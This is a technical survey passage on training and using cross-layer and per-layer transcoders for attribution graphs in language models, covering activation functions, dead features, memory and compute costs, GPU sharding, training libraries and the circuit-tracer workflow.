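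This may be fixable. Curt Tigges, who wrote the open training library *Cross-Layer Coding*, recommends on its PyPI page using BatchTopK and then converting to JumpReLU. His script then rescales the thresholds in each layer until L0 matches its value before conversion. He says the result often performs better than the dictionary did at the end of training, but he gives no figures. Zhuo and colleagues followed the original procedure, so their result is little evidence of how well his version works.

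Their own proposal is to share a token's budget among layers. Ordinary TopK gives every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same 10 features, though the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct. Cross-layer TopK ranks all of a token's features together by activation times decoder length, and keeps the top 360 wherever they fall. The team compared four CLTs with 32,768 features per layer, and computed graph scores on the same 100 prompts:

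| Activation function | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK, separate for each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK, shared across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 |
| TopK, shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

Sharing the budget across layers reduced the unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point, but it raised the replacement score by 0.04. Layer 16 received an average of 14.4 features, and the last layer received fewer than one. The dictionary reconstructed 27 layers better than ordinary TopK did and the last nine worse. Early layers received more features than the difficulty of reconstructing them would suggest, probably because an early feature can write to every later layer but counts only once toward the budget.

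JumpReLU did poorly in the table's comparison, but Lindsey and colleagues found it the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2. The two teams trained it with different penalties. Lindsey's team used the tanh penalty, while Zhuo's team used one from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), which is proportional to the square of the gap between the current L0 and a target. That penalty shrinks toward zero as the gap closes, and L0 stalled at 452 when the target was 360. The result is evidence against JumpReLU with that penalty, and leaves Anthropic's recipe untested on Qwen.

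Both teams agree that JumpReLU takes more tuning. Lindsey and colleagues warn that $\lambda$, $c$ and the learning rate affect one another, and they consider TopK or BatchTopK a solid alternative. A group that can do only one or two full training runs would do better with some form of TopK.

### Dead features

A dead feature is one that never activates on any text. It takes up memory and contributes nothing, and it tends to stay dead because an inactive feature receives no gradient under ReLU or TopK. Zhuo and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not fired during roughly the last 8.2 million tokens. By that measure, 41.2% of the features in their JumpReLU dictionary were dead (roughly 486,000 of 1.18 million), compared with about 3% in the TopK dictionaries.

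To prevent dead features, training can start with many features active and gradually reduce the number. Anthropic sets each feature's encoder bias so that about 10,000 features fire on every token at first, then reduces that number with a rising sparsity penalty. Zhuo and colleagues began with ten times their final TopK budget and reduced it over the first quarter of training. With JumpReLU, they found that many features died if L0 fell too fast.

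Anthropic also adds what it calls a pre-act loss. In Draye and colleagues' notation, with $h_i$ for the preactivation and $\exp(\tau)$ for the threshold, the loss for each token is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\exp(\tau) - h_i\right)\left\|W_{dec,i}\right\|.$$

A feature below its threshold is penalized in proportion to the gap, so training pushes it upwards until it activates on some token. The penalty coefficient has to be tiny (Anthropic uses 0.000003) because nearly every feature is inactive on any given token and is therefore penalized.

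The usual remedy for dead features in TopK dictionaries is an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK. It trains the dead features with the largest values to reconstruct the error left by the live features, which gives them a gradient and something useful to learn. An earlier Anthropic technique, ghost grads, helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones.

A low count of dead features can be misleading because the pre-act loss can keep features alive that add nothing meaningful to the computation, as Lindsey and colleagues caution. They found that TopK also produces many dead features without a remedy, so the gap between 41% and 3% may partly reflect the different remedies Zhuo's team used. To catch the problem early, Lindsey and colleagues advise tracking a running average of how often each feature fires, rather than the time since it last fired.

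### The August 2025 comparison of CLTs and PLTs

The broadest public comparison of designs appears in an August 2025 joint post from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. Lindsey and colleagues trained many dictionaries of varying sparsity on GPT-2 Small, each for 100 million tokens, and measured their replacement scores on 260 hand-picked prompts.

The comparison used designs with roughly equal numbers of parameters, since a CLT with the same number of features as a set of PLTs would be several times larger. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so the PLTs needed 12 encoder and 12 decoder matrices, while a CLT needed 12 encoders and 78 decoders. In total, the PLTs had about 3.1 million encoder and decoder vectors, and the CLT had about 2.9 million.

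The CLTs scored higher than the PLTs at the sparsity levels useful for graphs, up to a few hundred active features per token, even with only a quarter as many features. The team describes the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". A smaller set of tests on Llama-3.2-1B gave the same ranking, although the choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK hardly mattered there. Ameisen and colleagues had similarly found that, with the same training compute, their CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others.

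This is reasonable evidence for CLTs, but both models are small, and the main measure, the replacement score, tends to favour the shorter paths in CLT graphs. The original model may not take those shortcuts. The modest gap helps groups with limited resources, because PLTs are easier to train and still produce usable graphs.

### Cheaper substitutes for a CLT

Much of a CLT's cost lies in its decoders, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for designs that need fewer. One was the skip transcoder, a PLT with an added linear path from input to output:

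$$\hat{y}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell a^\ell + W_{skip}^\ell x^\ell + b_{dec}^\ell.$$

The sparsity penalty does not apply to the extra matrix, $W_{skip}$. This matrix also passes on whatever earlier features wrote to the residual stream, so each feature can indirectly affect later MLP outputs, much as in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

On GPT-2, skip transcoders had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were better only when very few features were active. This is probably because the skip path carries everything in the stream, including errors from earlier layers. If 80% of the signal entering the skip path comes from features and 20% from errors, all of it helps lower the reconstruction error, but only the 80% from features counts toward the replacement score. On Llama-3.2-1B, the reconstruction gain was large enough to outweigh this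 effect, and skip transcoders did better than ordinary PLTs, though still worse than CLTs.

The team's other main idea was the incremental CLT, in which all features that write to a given layer share that layer's decoder matrix. The program adds up each feature's activations from all layers so far and decodes the total:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

GPT-2 Small then needs 12 decoders instead of 78. Incremental CLTs scored about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, so sharing decoders removed the advantage of a CLT. With a skip connection added, they matched ordinary CLTs, which is surprising because skip connections did little for PLTs on the same model. The team was still investigating when it published. A variant in which each feature uses the same decoder vector for every layer it writes to needed extra scaling factors to work well, and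 did no better.

### Why matching the model's output did not help

Reconstruction error is measured separately at each layer, but researchers ultimately care about the model's final output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning a skip transcoder for GPT-2 to preserve that output. They trained it to minimize two quantities with equal weight, the reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the replacement model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

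The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so the replacement model's predictions became more like the original's. Unexplained variance barely changed, rising from 22.6% to 23%. But the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

The team did not establish why. One plausible explanation is that the two measurements use different models. KL divergence is measured on the full replacement model, where later transcoders can lower it by learning to compensate for earlier mistakes. The replacement score is measured on the local replacement model, where error nodes have already corrected those mistakes, so compensation doesn't help. The score depends instead on how much of each MLP's output the features reproduce, which had not improved. The drop is also small and comes from a single dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that putting more weight on reconstruction, or training on the whole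 model in a different way, might work better.

Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score itself and found the results unstable and noisy. Reconstruction error remains the standard objective. It tracks the replacement score closely within one design but is a poor guide for comparing designs, as the skip transcoders show. In the Qwen comparison, too, JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

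### How sparse should the dictionary be?

Lindsey and colleagues advise training with five to ten times more active features than the final graph should keep. This makes sense because the sparsity penalty applies to all text alike, before anyone knows which prompt the researcher will trace. During pruning, which comes afterwards, features can be selected by their influence on one particular answer. Whatever an overly sparse dictionary fails to represent becomes part of an error node, and no later step can recover it. A dictionary can also be too dense, because pruning a very dense graph to a readable size removes many features that each had some influence.

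For a graph with about 15 features per token, the advice implies an L0 of 75 to 150. Ameisen and colleagues arrived at a similar range by looking at graphs in their interface, and generally aimed for the low hundreds. The estimate is based on GPT-2, so it is only a starting point for larger models.

Increasing the number of active features or the size of the dictionary reduces error, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features per layer lowered unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the first trend continued far beyond the range they tested, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features per layer.

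### Matryoshka and low-rank designs

In a standard dictionary, a specific feature can take over cases that belong to a general one. A feature for Texas, for example, might stop a feature for US states from activating on "Texas", and a graph would then be missing a step that a reader would expect. This is called absorption. Matryoshka training addresses it by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones and adding up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

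$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \sum_{m \in M} \left\| y - \hat{y}_{1:m} \right\|^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ features. The first few hundred features, say, have to give a fair reconstruction on their own, which pushes them towards broad concepts and leaves the details to later ones.

Google DeepMind (2025) used the technique for Gemma Scope 2, its collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. *How does My Model Fail?* (2025) applies it to a transcoder trained on a classifier of physical plausibility rather than on a language model. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed as an open question whether the technique would make CLT features and graphs more interpretable, and neither project answers it. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in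 another training run.

Low-rank designs aim instead to reduce the number of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that CLT decoders are quite redundant, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one linear map between each pair of layers, shared by all features, might capture most of the benefit. The most similar design tested so far is for crosscoders, which are dictionaries that read several layers at once and reconstruct them all. *fmxcoders* (2026) builds a crosscoder's vectors from a smaller set of shared components, instead of storing separate vectors for every feature at every layer. Crosscoders reconstruct activations and do not replace MLPs, so it still has to be shown that a low-rank CLT can keep its replacement score.

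The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more radical proposal to replace transcoders with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Each transform is active on only a few inputs, and a single transform could cover a computation that transcoders split into many narrow features.

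## How much memory, storage and computing time does training take?

A CLT usually has far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the model it is meant to explain. A set of PLTs is several times smaller, and a group can train it one layer at a time. Most of the practical difficulty of training a CLT comes from its size and the need to train all its layers together.

### Counting the parameters

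Suppose a model has $L$ layers and works with vectors of $d$ numbers, and a CLT has $F$ features in each layer. Every feature has one encoder vector, so the encoders contain $LFd$ parameters. The $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices have $Fd$ parameters each. Ignoring biases and thresholds, the totals are

$$N_{CLT} = LFd + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,Fd = \frac{L(L+3)}{2}\,Fd, \qquad N_{PLT} = 2LFd.$$

For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT is $(L+3)/4$ times as large as a set of PLTs with the same number of features, so the gap widens as models get deeper.

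Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. With 65,536 features per layer, $Fd$ is about 134 million, so the encoders have 2.1 billion parameters and the decoders 18.3 billion, for a total of 20.4 billion. PLTs with the same number of features would have 4.3 billion parameters, and Llama itself has about 1.2 billion.

Draye and colleagues used CLT-Forge to train a CLT of exactly this size, with 32 features per model dimension. The 27.4 billion parameters they report for Llama-3.2-1B are for a larger CLT, with 48 features per dimension. Their formula also omits the decoders that features use to write to their own layer. With those included, the larger CLT would have 30.6 billion parameters.

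### Memory during training

The parameters take up only a small part of the memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also stores two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Lindsey and colleagues could store a dictionary's parameters as 16-bit numbers, but training became unstable unless Adam's averages had 32 bits. They also needed stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are not always lost.

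On this scheme, each parameter needs 12 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's averages. The table applies this figure to four cases. The first two are the CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained, the third is a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters, and the last is the Qwen CLT from Zhuo and colleagues.

| Model | Layers × width | Features per layer | PLT parameters | CLT parameters | Adam's averages (CLT) | Total (CLT) |
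|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 × 768 | 24,576 | 0.45 billion | 1.7 billion | 14 GB | 20 GB |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 × 2,048 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 20.4 billion | 163 GB | 245 GB |
| An 8B model | 32 × 4,096 | 65,536 | 17.2 billion | 150 billion | 1,200 GB | 1,800 GB |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 × 4,096 | 32,768 | 9.7 billion | 94 billion | 750 GB | 1,130 GB |

An H100, the Nvidia data-centre GPU that several of these groups used, has 80 GB of memory. The Llama CLT therefore needs at least four of them and the 8B example at least 23, before counting activations. With a batch of 8,192 tokens, the Llama CLT also produces 8.6 billion feature values at each step, which take another 17 GB at 16 bits each.

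PLTs for Llama would need 52 GB in total, or only about 3 GB if trained one layer at a time. The layers of a CLT have to train together, because the features in layer 1 help reconstruct every later layer. The largest CLT for Llama-3.2-1B that would fit on a single H100, again not counting activations, has about 21,000 features per layer.

Lindsey and colleagues had some success with a version of Adam that drops the average of recent gradients, which halves the optimiser's memory. In some cases they could also store Adam's averages in 8 bits, which would reduce the Llama figure from 163 GB to 41 GB. They describe both methods as promising but not yet settled. Another common technique, gradient accumulation, processes a large batch in several pieces and updates the parameters once at the end. It saves memory on activations but does not reduce the 245 GB, and very small pieces leave the GPU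 underused.

### Storing the activations or recomputing them

A dictionary is trained on the vectors that enter and leave each MLP. Llama-3.2-1B produces 32 of these vectors per token, each with 2,048 numbers, which take up 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Storing them for a billion tokens takes 131 TB, which matches the "over 130 TB" reported by Lindsey and colleagues. Qwen3-8B-Base produces 590 kilobytes per token, so storing the vectors for all 3.2 billion tokens that Zhuo and colleagues trained on would have taken about 1.9 petabytes.

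Ameisen and colleagues store the activations on a distributed file system and load them during training. Lindsey and colleagues point out that groups that rent their computers have to keep the files and the GPUs with the same cloud provider, because moving this much data out of a cloud is very expensive. For most researchers, they recommend a rolling buffer that holds activations for a million or more tokens at a time and is refilled as training uses them up. For Llama-3.2-1B, the activations for a million tokens take 131 GB. Zhuo and colleagues kept a smaller pool for Qwen, which took about 97 GB at 16 bits.

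EleutherAI's clt-training library has no buffer. It runs the language model on each batch and trains on the results immediately, which saves memory and simplifies the program but prevents shuffling.

Recomputing activations adds little arithmetic to training. Running Llama takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 billion. Training the 20.4-billion-parameter CLT takes about 6 per parameter (2 to compute the output and 4 for the gradients), or 122 billion. Running the model therefore adds about 2%, though the percentage is higher once the CLT's training skips inactive features. Storing activations is worthwhile when a group uses them repeatedly, for example to compare several sparsity settings. Draye and colleagues found that reading stored activations was faster than recomputing them, but writing the files took time, so storage saved time overall only after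 several uses. Writing the files on many machines in parallel can reduce the number of uses needed.

CLT-Forge saves storage by rounding each activation to one of 256 levels and then applying an ordinary compression program. Draye and colleagues report that this makes the data up to 3.6 times smaller, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. They do not compare dictionaries trained on compressed and uncompressed activations, so the effect of that error on the finished CLT is unknown.

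Compression reportedly reduced the activations for a 300-million-token Llama run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, but 300 million tokens at 131 kilobytes each come to 39 TB before compression. A total of 20 TB would be correct for 8-bit numbers, or for the MLP inputs without the outputs. Dividing 39 TB by a compression ratio of 3.6 gives about 11 TB, which is a safer figure for anyone planning a similar run. Without compression, reading 39 TB during 17 hours of training requires a disk speed of more than 600 MB per second.

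### Splitting a dictionary across GPUs

The simplest way to use several GPUs is data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the dictionary and works on different tokens. A CLT for Llama is too big for this, so each GPU can hold only part of the dictionary, which is called sharding.

Ameisen and colleagues split the features across GPUs. All GPUs receive the same tokens, and each computes what its own features contribute to every MLP output. The GPUs then add up their contributions over the network (an all-reduce). Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic for PLTs as for a CLT, but a CLT sends $L$ times as much data over the network because its features write to many layers. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a batch of 8,192 tokens requires adding up 1.2 billion numbers. When a dictionary outgrows a single machine, which usually has eight GPUs, this data must also travel between machines,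 and Lindsey and colleagues warn that slow connections there can severely reduce training speed.

The alternative is to split the decoder by model dimension. Each GPU stores a slice of every decoder vector, for example the first 512 of 4,096 numbers, and computes the same slice of every MLP output. It can then measure the reconstruction error on its slice alone, which avoids a large all-reduce. Each GPU still needs a list of the active features from the whole dictionary, but that list is short, with about 2.9 million entries for the Qwen batch at 360 active features per token. The GPUs also have to exchange candidate scores to find the top 360.

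EleutherAI compared the two schemes on four A40s, which are older GPUs than the H100. Splitting by model dimension reached 47.8% of the theoretical speed, and splitting by feature reached 40%. The advantage of splitting by model dimension depends on sparsity, and a program that sends every feature value, including the zeros, would do better to split by feature.

Google DeepMind's team found another way to speed up TopK, which is to select the same number of top features on each GPU independently. This keeps the data in regular blocks, but each feature is then ranked only against others on the same GPU. In August 2025 the team had not yet decided whether the gain in speed was worth that restriction.

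### Skipping the inactive features

Only a few hundred of a CLT's features are active on any token, but ordinary matrix multiplication processes all of them. Sparse kernels are GPU programs that look up only the decoder vectors of active features. They matter more for CLTs than for PLTs because a CLT has many more decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that sparse kernels could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to $L/2$, but had not implemented them.

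Zhuo and colleagues timed several schemes for Qwen on 128 GPUs, with 8,192 tokens per step:

| Scheme | Computing | Communication | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder split by feature | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.025 s |
| Decoder split by model dimension, no sparse kernel | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 0.552 s |
| Decoder split by model dimension, best sparse kernel | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 0.355 s |

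Changing how the decoder was split accounts for about 70% of the time saved. The sparse kernel reduces the number of operations in a training step by a factor of about 56, according to the team's formulas, but computing time fell by only 38% between the second and third rows.

Memory speed probably explains much of the difference. An ordinary multiplication fetches a decoder vector once and uses it for many tokens, whereas a sparse kernel fetches the vector again for every token where its feature is active. EleutherAI could predict the running time of the best sparse kernels almost exactly from the amount of data they fetched.

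The choice of kernel also affects speed. In EleutherAI's benchmark, a forward pass took 1.87 seconds with PyTorch's standard `embedding_bag` function and 0.84 seconds with specialised kernels from OpenAI and Meta. PyTorch's built-in CSR format took 0.87 seconds, and Lindsey and colleagues recommend it for most purposes because it is more flexible. Zhuo's and Draye's teams both used `embedding_bag`, so their programs might run faster with a different kernel, although results can differ on other hardware.

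Sparse kernels don't help at the start of training with Anthropic's recipe, when thousands of features are active at once. For a dictionary with 32 features per model dimension, Draye and colleagues found that the sparse method became faster below roughly 100 active features. CLT-Forge tracks the number of active features and switches to the sparse method automatically, which it did about a third of the way through the Llama run. JumpReLU's substitute gradient also reaches some inactive features, so a program that skips all inactive features changes the training method slightly. Ameisen and colleagues thought that this might not matter but had not tested it.

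### The CLT-Forge run on Llama

Draye and colleagues give the most complete public account of training a CLT on modest hardware. They trained the 20.4-billion-parameter CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on 307 million tokens of web text in 17 hours and 35 minutes, on one machine with eight H100s. A smaller CLT for GPT-2, trained on 209 million tokens, took about five hours on the same hardware.

The Llama dictionary explained 74.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with an average L0 of 22.5. If that average is per layer, the total is about 360 active features per token, the same number that Zhuo and colleagues allowed for their Qwen CLT.

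The quality of the resulting graphs is less well documented. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for the GPT-2 and Llama dictionaries together. They don't give separate figures for Llama or describe the test prompts. Their example graph, for GPT-2 completing "The opposite of 'large' is", has a replacement score of 0.77. These scores can't be compared with the average of 0.617 that Zhuo and colleagues measured on Qwen, because they used 100 prompts selected to exclude easy predictions.

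Draye and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, CLT-Forge is the first open-source implementation for training CLTs on a model with a billion parameters. Others had trained such CLTs earlier. Lindsey and colleagues reported results for CLTs on Llama-3.2-1B in August 2025 and released several pre-trained CLTs with those results. Bluelightai's collection *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders*, last updated in December 2025, has CLTs for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

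These published dictionaries alone don't refute the claim, because the code that trained them may not have been public. But EleutherAI's clt-training was public by August 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues discuss its design in terms of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Draye and colleagues themselves cite it as an existing library for large-scale CLT training. The claim is therefore doubtful as worded. CLT-Forge's clearer contribution is to combine training with feature descriptions, graphs and an interface, and to publish the settings, hardware and duration of a full run.

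### Which library trains what

Choosing a training library is simplest for PLTs. The package page *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes EleutherAI's sparsify, which trains SAEs with a single command, or transcoders if the user adds `--transcode`. SAELens and dictionary_learning are other general-purpose libraries, built mainly for SAEs.

CLTs need more specialised software. EleutherAI's clt-training is a modified copy of sparsify. Curt Tigges's Cross-Layer Coding, packaged as decode-clt, trains only CLTs, and its PyPI page gives commands for running it on one or four GPUs.

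| Library | Dictionaries | Source of activations | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparsify | SAEs and PLTs | Computed during training | Example for a model with 160 million parameters |
| clt-training | CLTs with TopK | Computed during training, without shuffling | Speed test on four A40s |
| Cross-Layer Coding | CLTs with JumpReLU, ReLU, TopK or BatchTopK | Read from disk or fetched from a server | GPT-2 on one or four GPUs |
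| CLT-Forge | CLTs with JumpReLU or TopK | Read from compressed files or computed during training | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on eight H100s |

Cross-Layer Coding can also share decoders between layers. For Llama-3.2-1B, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 136 to 16, making the CLT no larger than a set of PLTs. In Lindsey and colleagues' tests, a CLT with shared decoders matched an ordinary CLT only with a skip connection, which the library also offers.

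A group with little disk space would do better with clt-training, which stores no activations. CLT-Forge suits a group that has a full eight-GPU machine and plans several runs on the same data. Draye and colleagues also list two smaller CLT libraries that rely on data parallelism, which limits them to models about the size of GPT-2.

### What a run costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to train CLTs for two open-weight models from Google. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features in total, trained on a billion tokens, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or about 210 H100-hours. For Gemma 2 9B, they assumed 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, which would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 3,844 H100-hours. Both figures in H100-hours assume that the GPUs run at 50% of their maximum speed.

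Operation counts calculated from the model dimensions are about 5% higher than the published estimates for both CLTs. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so the smaller CLT would have about 67 billion parameters. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training it on a billion tokens takes $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The same calculation for the 9B model gives a CLT of about 400 billion parameters and $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

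The assumed speed is harder for outsiders to match. By the same rule, the CLT-Forge run on Llama needed $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which eight H100s at 50% of their maximum speed would finish in under three hours, but the run took more than 17. Draye and colleagues do not say why it took longer, but loading data, communication between GPUs and small batches could all have contributed. Anthropic's estimates are therefore best read as what a well-tuned program could achieve.

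H100 rental prices vary by provider and over time. The table uses a round figure of $3 per GPU-hour for illustration.

| CLT | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, CLT-Forge, measured | 41 | $120 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CLT-Forge, measured | 141 | $420 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's estimate | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Anthropic's estimate | 3,844 | $11,500 |

If the Gemma runs were as slow relative to the ideal as the Llama run, they would cost about $4,200 and $78,000 instead.

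The estimate for the Qwen CLT is higher than both Gemma estimates in GPU-hours. At 0.355 seconds per step, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours on 128 GPUs, or 4,900 GPU-hours. Without the faster decoding, it would have taken about 14,200 GPU-hours. Neither figure includes running Qwen to produce the activations. Zhuo and colleagues do not name the type of GPU, so a price would be guesswork. They write that computing costs kept them from training anything larger.

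These figures are all for a single successful run. Tuning JumpReLU's penalty can take several runs, each using about as much computing time as the first. Trying five penalties on Llama at CLT-Forge's speed would take about 700 H100-hours, or $2,100 at the assumed price, although all five runs could share one set of stored activations.

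## What software computes, labels, displays and tests the graphs?

For a model that already has trained transcoders, the open-source library circuit-tracer computes the graph, displays it and runs the interventions that test it. Computing the graph for a short prompt can take only seconds. Working out what the features mean and sorting them into groups can take a researcher an hour or two, and in 2026 several teams published ways to automate this work.

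### One prompt, from loading to intervention

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the library on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope transcoders. The analysis takes five calls in Python:

| Step | Call | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model and transcoders | `ReplacementModel.from_pretrained` | A `ReplacementModel` object in memory |
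| Compute the graph | `attribute` | A `Graph` object, which the user can save as a `.pt` file |
| Prune it | `create_graph_files` | A folder of files for the interface |
| Display it | `serve` | An interactive page in the browser |
| Test it | `feature_intervention` | New logits and feature activations |

The first call needs only the names of the model and the set of transcoders. It downloads both from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and combines them into one object.

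The second call runs the prompt, selects up to ten likely output tokens to explain, and returns a `Graph` object containing a matrix of the direct effects between nodes. The `.pt` file is worth keeping because it holds the unpruned graph, so another researcher can try different pruning thresholds without repeating the attribution.

A user can also trace the difference between two outputs. For example, subtracting the logit for "football" from the logit for "basketball" would give a graph of what made one word more likely than the other.

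The third call prunes the graph, with thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges in the published example. On the package page, Hanna and colleagues also describe a command-line version that runs the first four steps with one command but defaults to 98% for edges. Anyone who publishes a graph should therefore state both the node and edge thresholds.

### Keeping the computation small

Transcoders can be much larger than the model, so circuit-tracer by default leaves the decoder vectors on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed. This works well because the program has to check every encoder vector to find the active features, but then uses only those features' decoder vectors.

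The memory saving is greatest for CLTs. The larger of the two CLTs available for Gemma 2 2B has about 2.5 million features, and each writes to 13.5 layers on average. At 16 bits per number, its decoders take up about 156 GB, roughly twice the memory of an H100. Hanna and colleagues say that a model with its transcoders needs about as much memory as the model alone. That is reasonable for the Gemma Scope PLTs, whose encoders take up about 2 GB, but less so for the large CLT, whose encoders take up almost 12 GB. The package can now also load encoders on demand.

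Long prompts activate more features, and the memory needed for the matrix of effects grows with the square of their number. The command-line version therefore stops at 7,500 features unless the user changes the limit. A matrix of that size has about 56 million entries and takes 225 MB at 32 bits per entry. Four times as many features would need 3.6 GB. The program groups backward passes into batches of 256, so 7,500 features take about 30 batches.

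### TransformerLens or NNsight

Circuit-tracer uses one of two libraries to read and change a model's activations. TransformerLens, the default, has its own implementation of each model architecture. It is fast and memory-efficient, but it works only with architectures that someone has added, which include most Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

NNsight works with models as Hugging Face distributes them, so it covers nearly all language models there. It is slower than TransformerLens and uses more memory, and Hanna and colleagues still call it experimental. There is little reason to choose it for Gemma 2 2B, but circuit-tracer supports Gemma 3 models only through NNsight. Where both libraries support a model, tracing one prompt with each is a quick way to catch an error in either.

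### Reading and sharing the graph

The fourth call starts a small web server on the user's computer and displays the graph in a version of Anthropic's interface. One part of the screen shows the whole graph, and another lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and the nodes it most affects. A third shows the texts on which the selected feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes and suppresses. In the fourth, the user can build a simplified diagram. Clicking a node while holding Ctrl adds it to the diagram, and clicking several nodes while holding G merges them into a supernode.

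Hanna and colleagues annotated a Spanish version of the Michael Jordan prompt in this way. Their supernodes include "basketball", "sports", "play" and "Spanish / non-English text". The page's URL stores the whole diagram, with each supernode written as a label followed by the codes of its members, such as `21_4818_6` for feature 4818 of layer 21 at token position 6. Others can open the same diagram from the URL alone, and a script can read the codes and use them to intervene on those features.

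Neuronpedia's interface can also display graphs made with other programs. According to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), the site publishes formal descriptions of two file types, one for graphs and one for feature details. Both follow Anthropic's original formats and use JSON, a common text format for structured data. A validator on the site lists any errors or missing fields in an uploaded file. The shared format also lets other people build tools for graphs they did not make. Circuit-Motifs, for example, searches any compatible graph for recurring patterns of connections.

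### Running an intervention

The last call takes a list of changes, each with a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. In the published example, `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)` sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The call returns the new logits and activations of all features. A researcher who suppresses the "basketball" features can check whether "basketball" became less likely and whether later features changed as the graph predicts.

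The user has to decide how far a change may spread. By default, the program recomputes each layer in turn, so the change can affect features between it and the output. In constrained patching, the user chooses a range of layers, and the program holds the MLP outputs there at their recorded values, apart from the intended change. Other features can be affected only after that range. A third setting measures only direct effects. Researchers should state which setting they used when they publish a result, because the same change can have a different effect under each.

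The program can also keep a change in place while the model generates several tokens. On Neuronpedia, users can add features to the diagram and press a "Steer" button to intervene on Gemma 2 2B without writing code.

### Adding a model or a dictionary

The library accepts transcoders from any training program. To add a set, a user has to supply:

- the trained weights of a transcoder for every MLP layer of the model;
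- a configuration file that states where each transcoder reads from the model and where it writes;
- the texts that most activate each feature, in Neuronpedia's format;
- in some cases, a short function that converts the weights into circuit-tracer's own transcoder objects.

The texts probably take the most work, since producing them requires running the model and all its transcoders over a large body of text. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues had not yet released their code for this step, and they expected users to upload everything to Hugging Face.

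Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the library can now load feature data from the user's own computer and supports PLTs with a TopK activation function. Version 0.5.0 also lists ready-made transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion in the paper.

Users should record which copy of the code they ran, because the Python package index page for version 0.5.0 lists two repositories. The build record points to a personal copy, Caerii/circuit-tracer, while the citation gives decoderesearch/circuit-tracer. The two may contain the same code, but users can't tell from the package page.

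### EleutherAI's Attribute

Attribute implements the same algorithm as circuit-tracer and became public at about the same time. Hanna and colleagues mention it only in a footnote and do not compare the two libraries' speed or output. Circuit-tracer has the advantage of a published paper, tutorials and direct integration with Neuronpedia.

Researchers can still check one library against the other. Given the same model, transcoders and prompt, both should compute the same edge weights apart from rounding, because the calculation involves no random choices. EleutherAI has uploaded a graph of the small model Gelu-4L to Neuronpedia, so its researchers can produce files in the common format.

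### How features get their descriptions

Training produces features without names. To find out what a feature represents, software runs the model over a large body of text, records the feature's activation on every token and keeps sample texts from different activation ranges. The texts with the highest activations are usually the most informative. The software also lists the output tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses.

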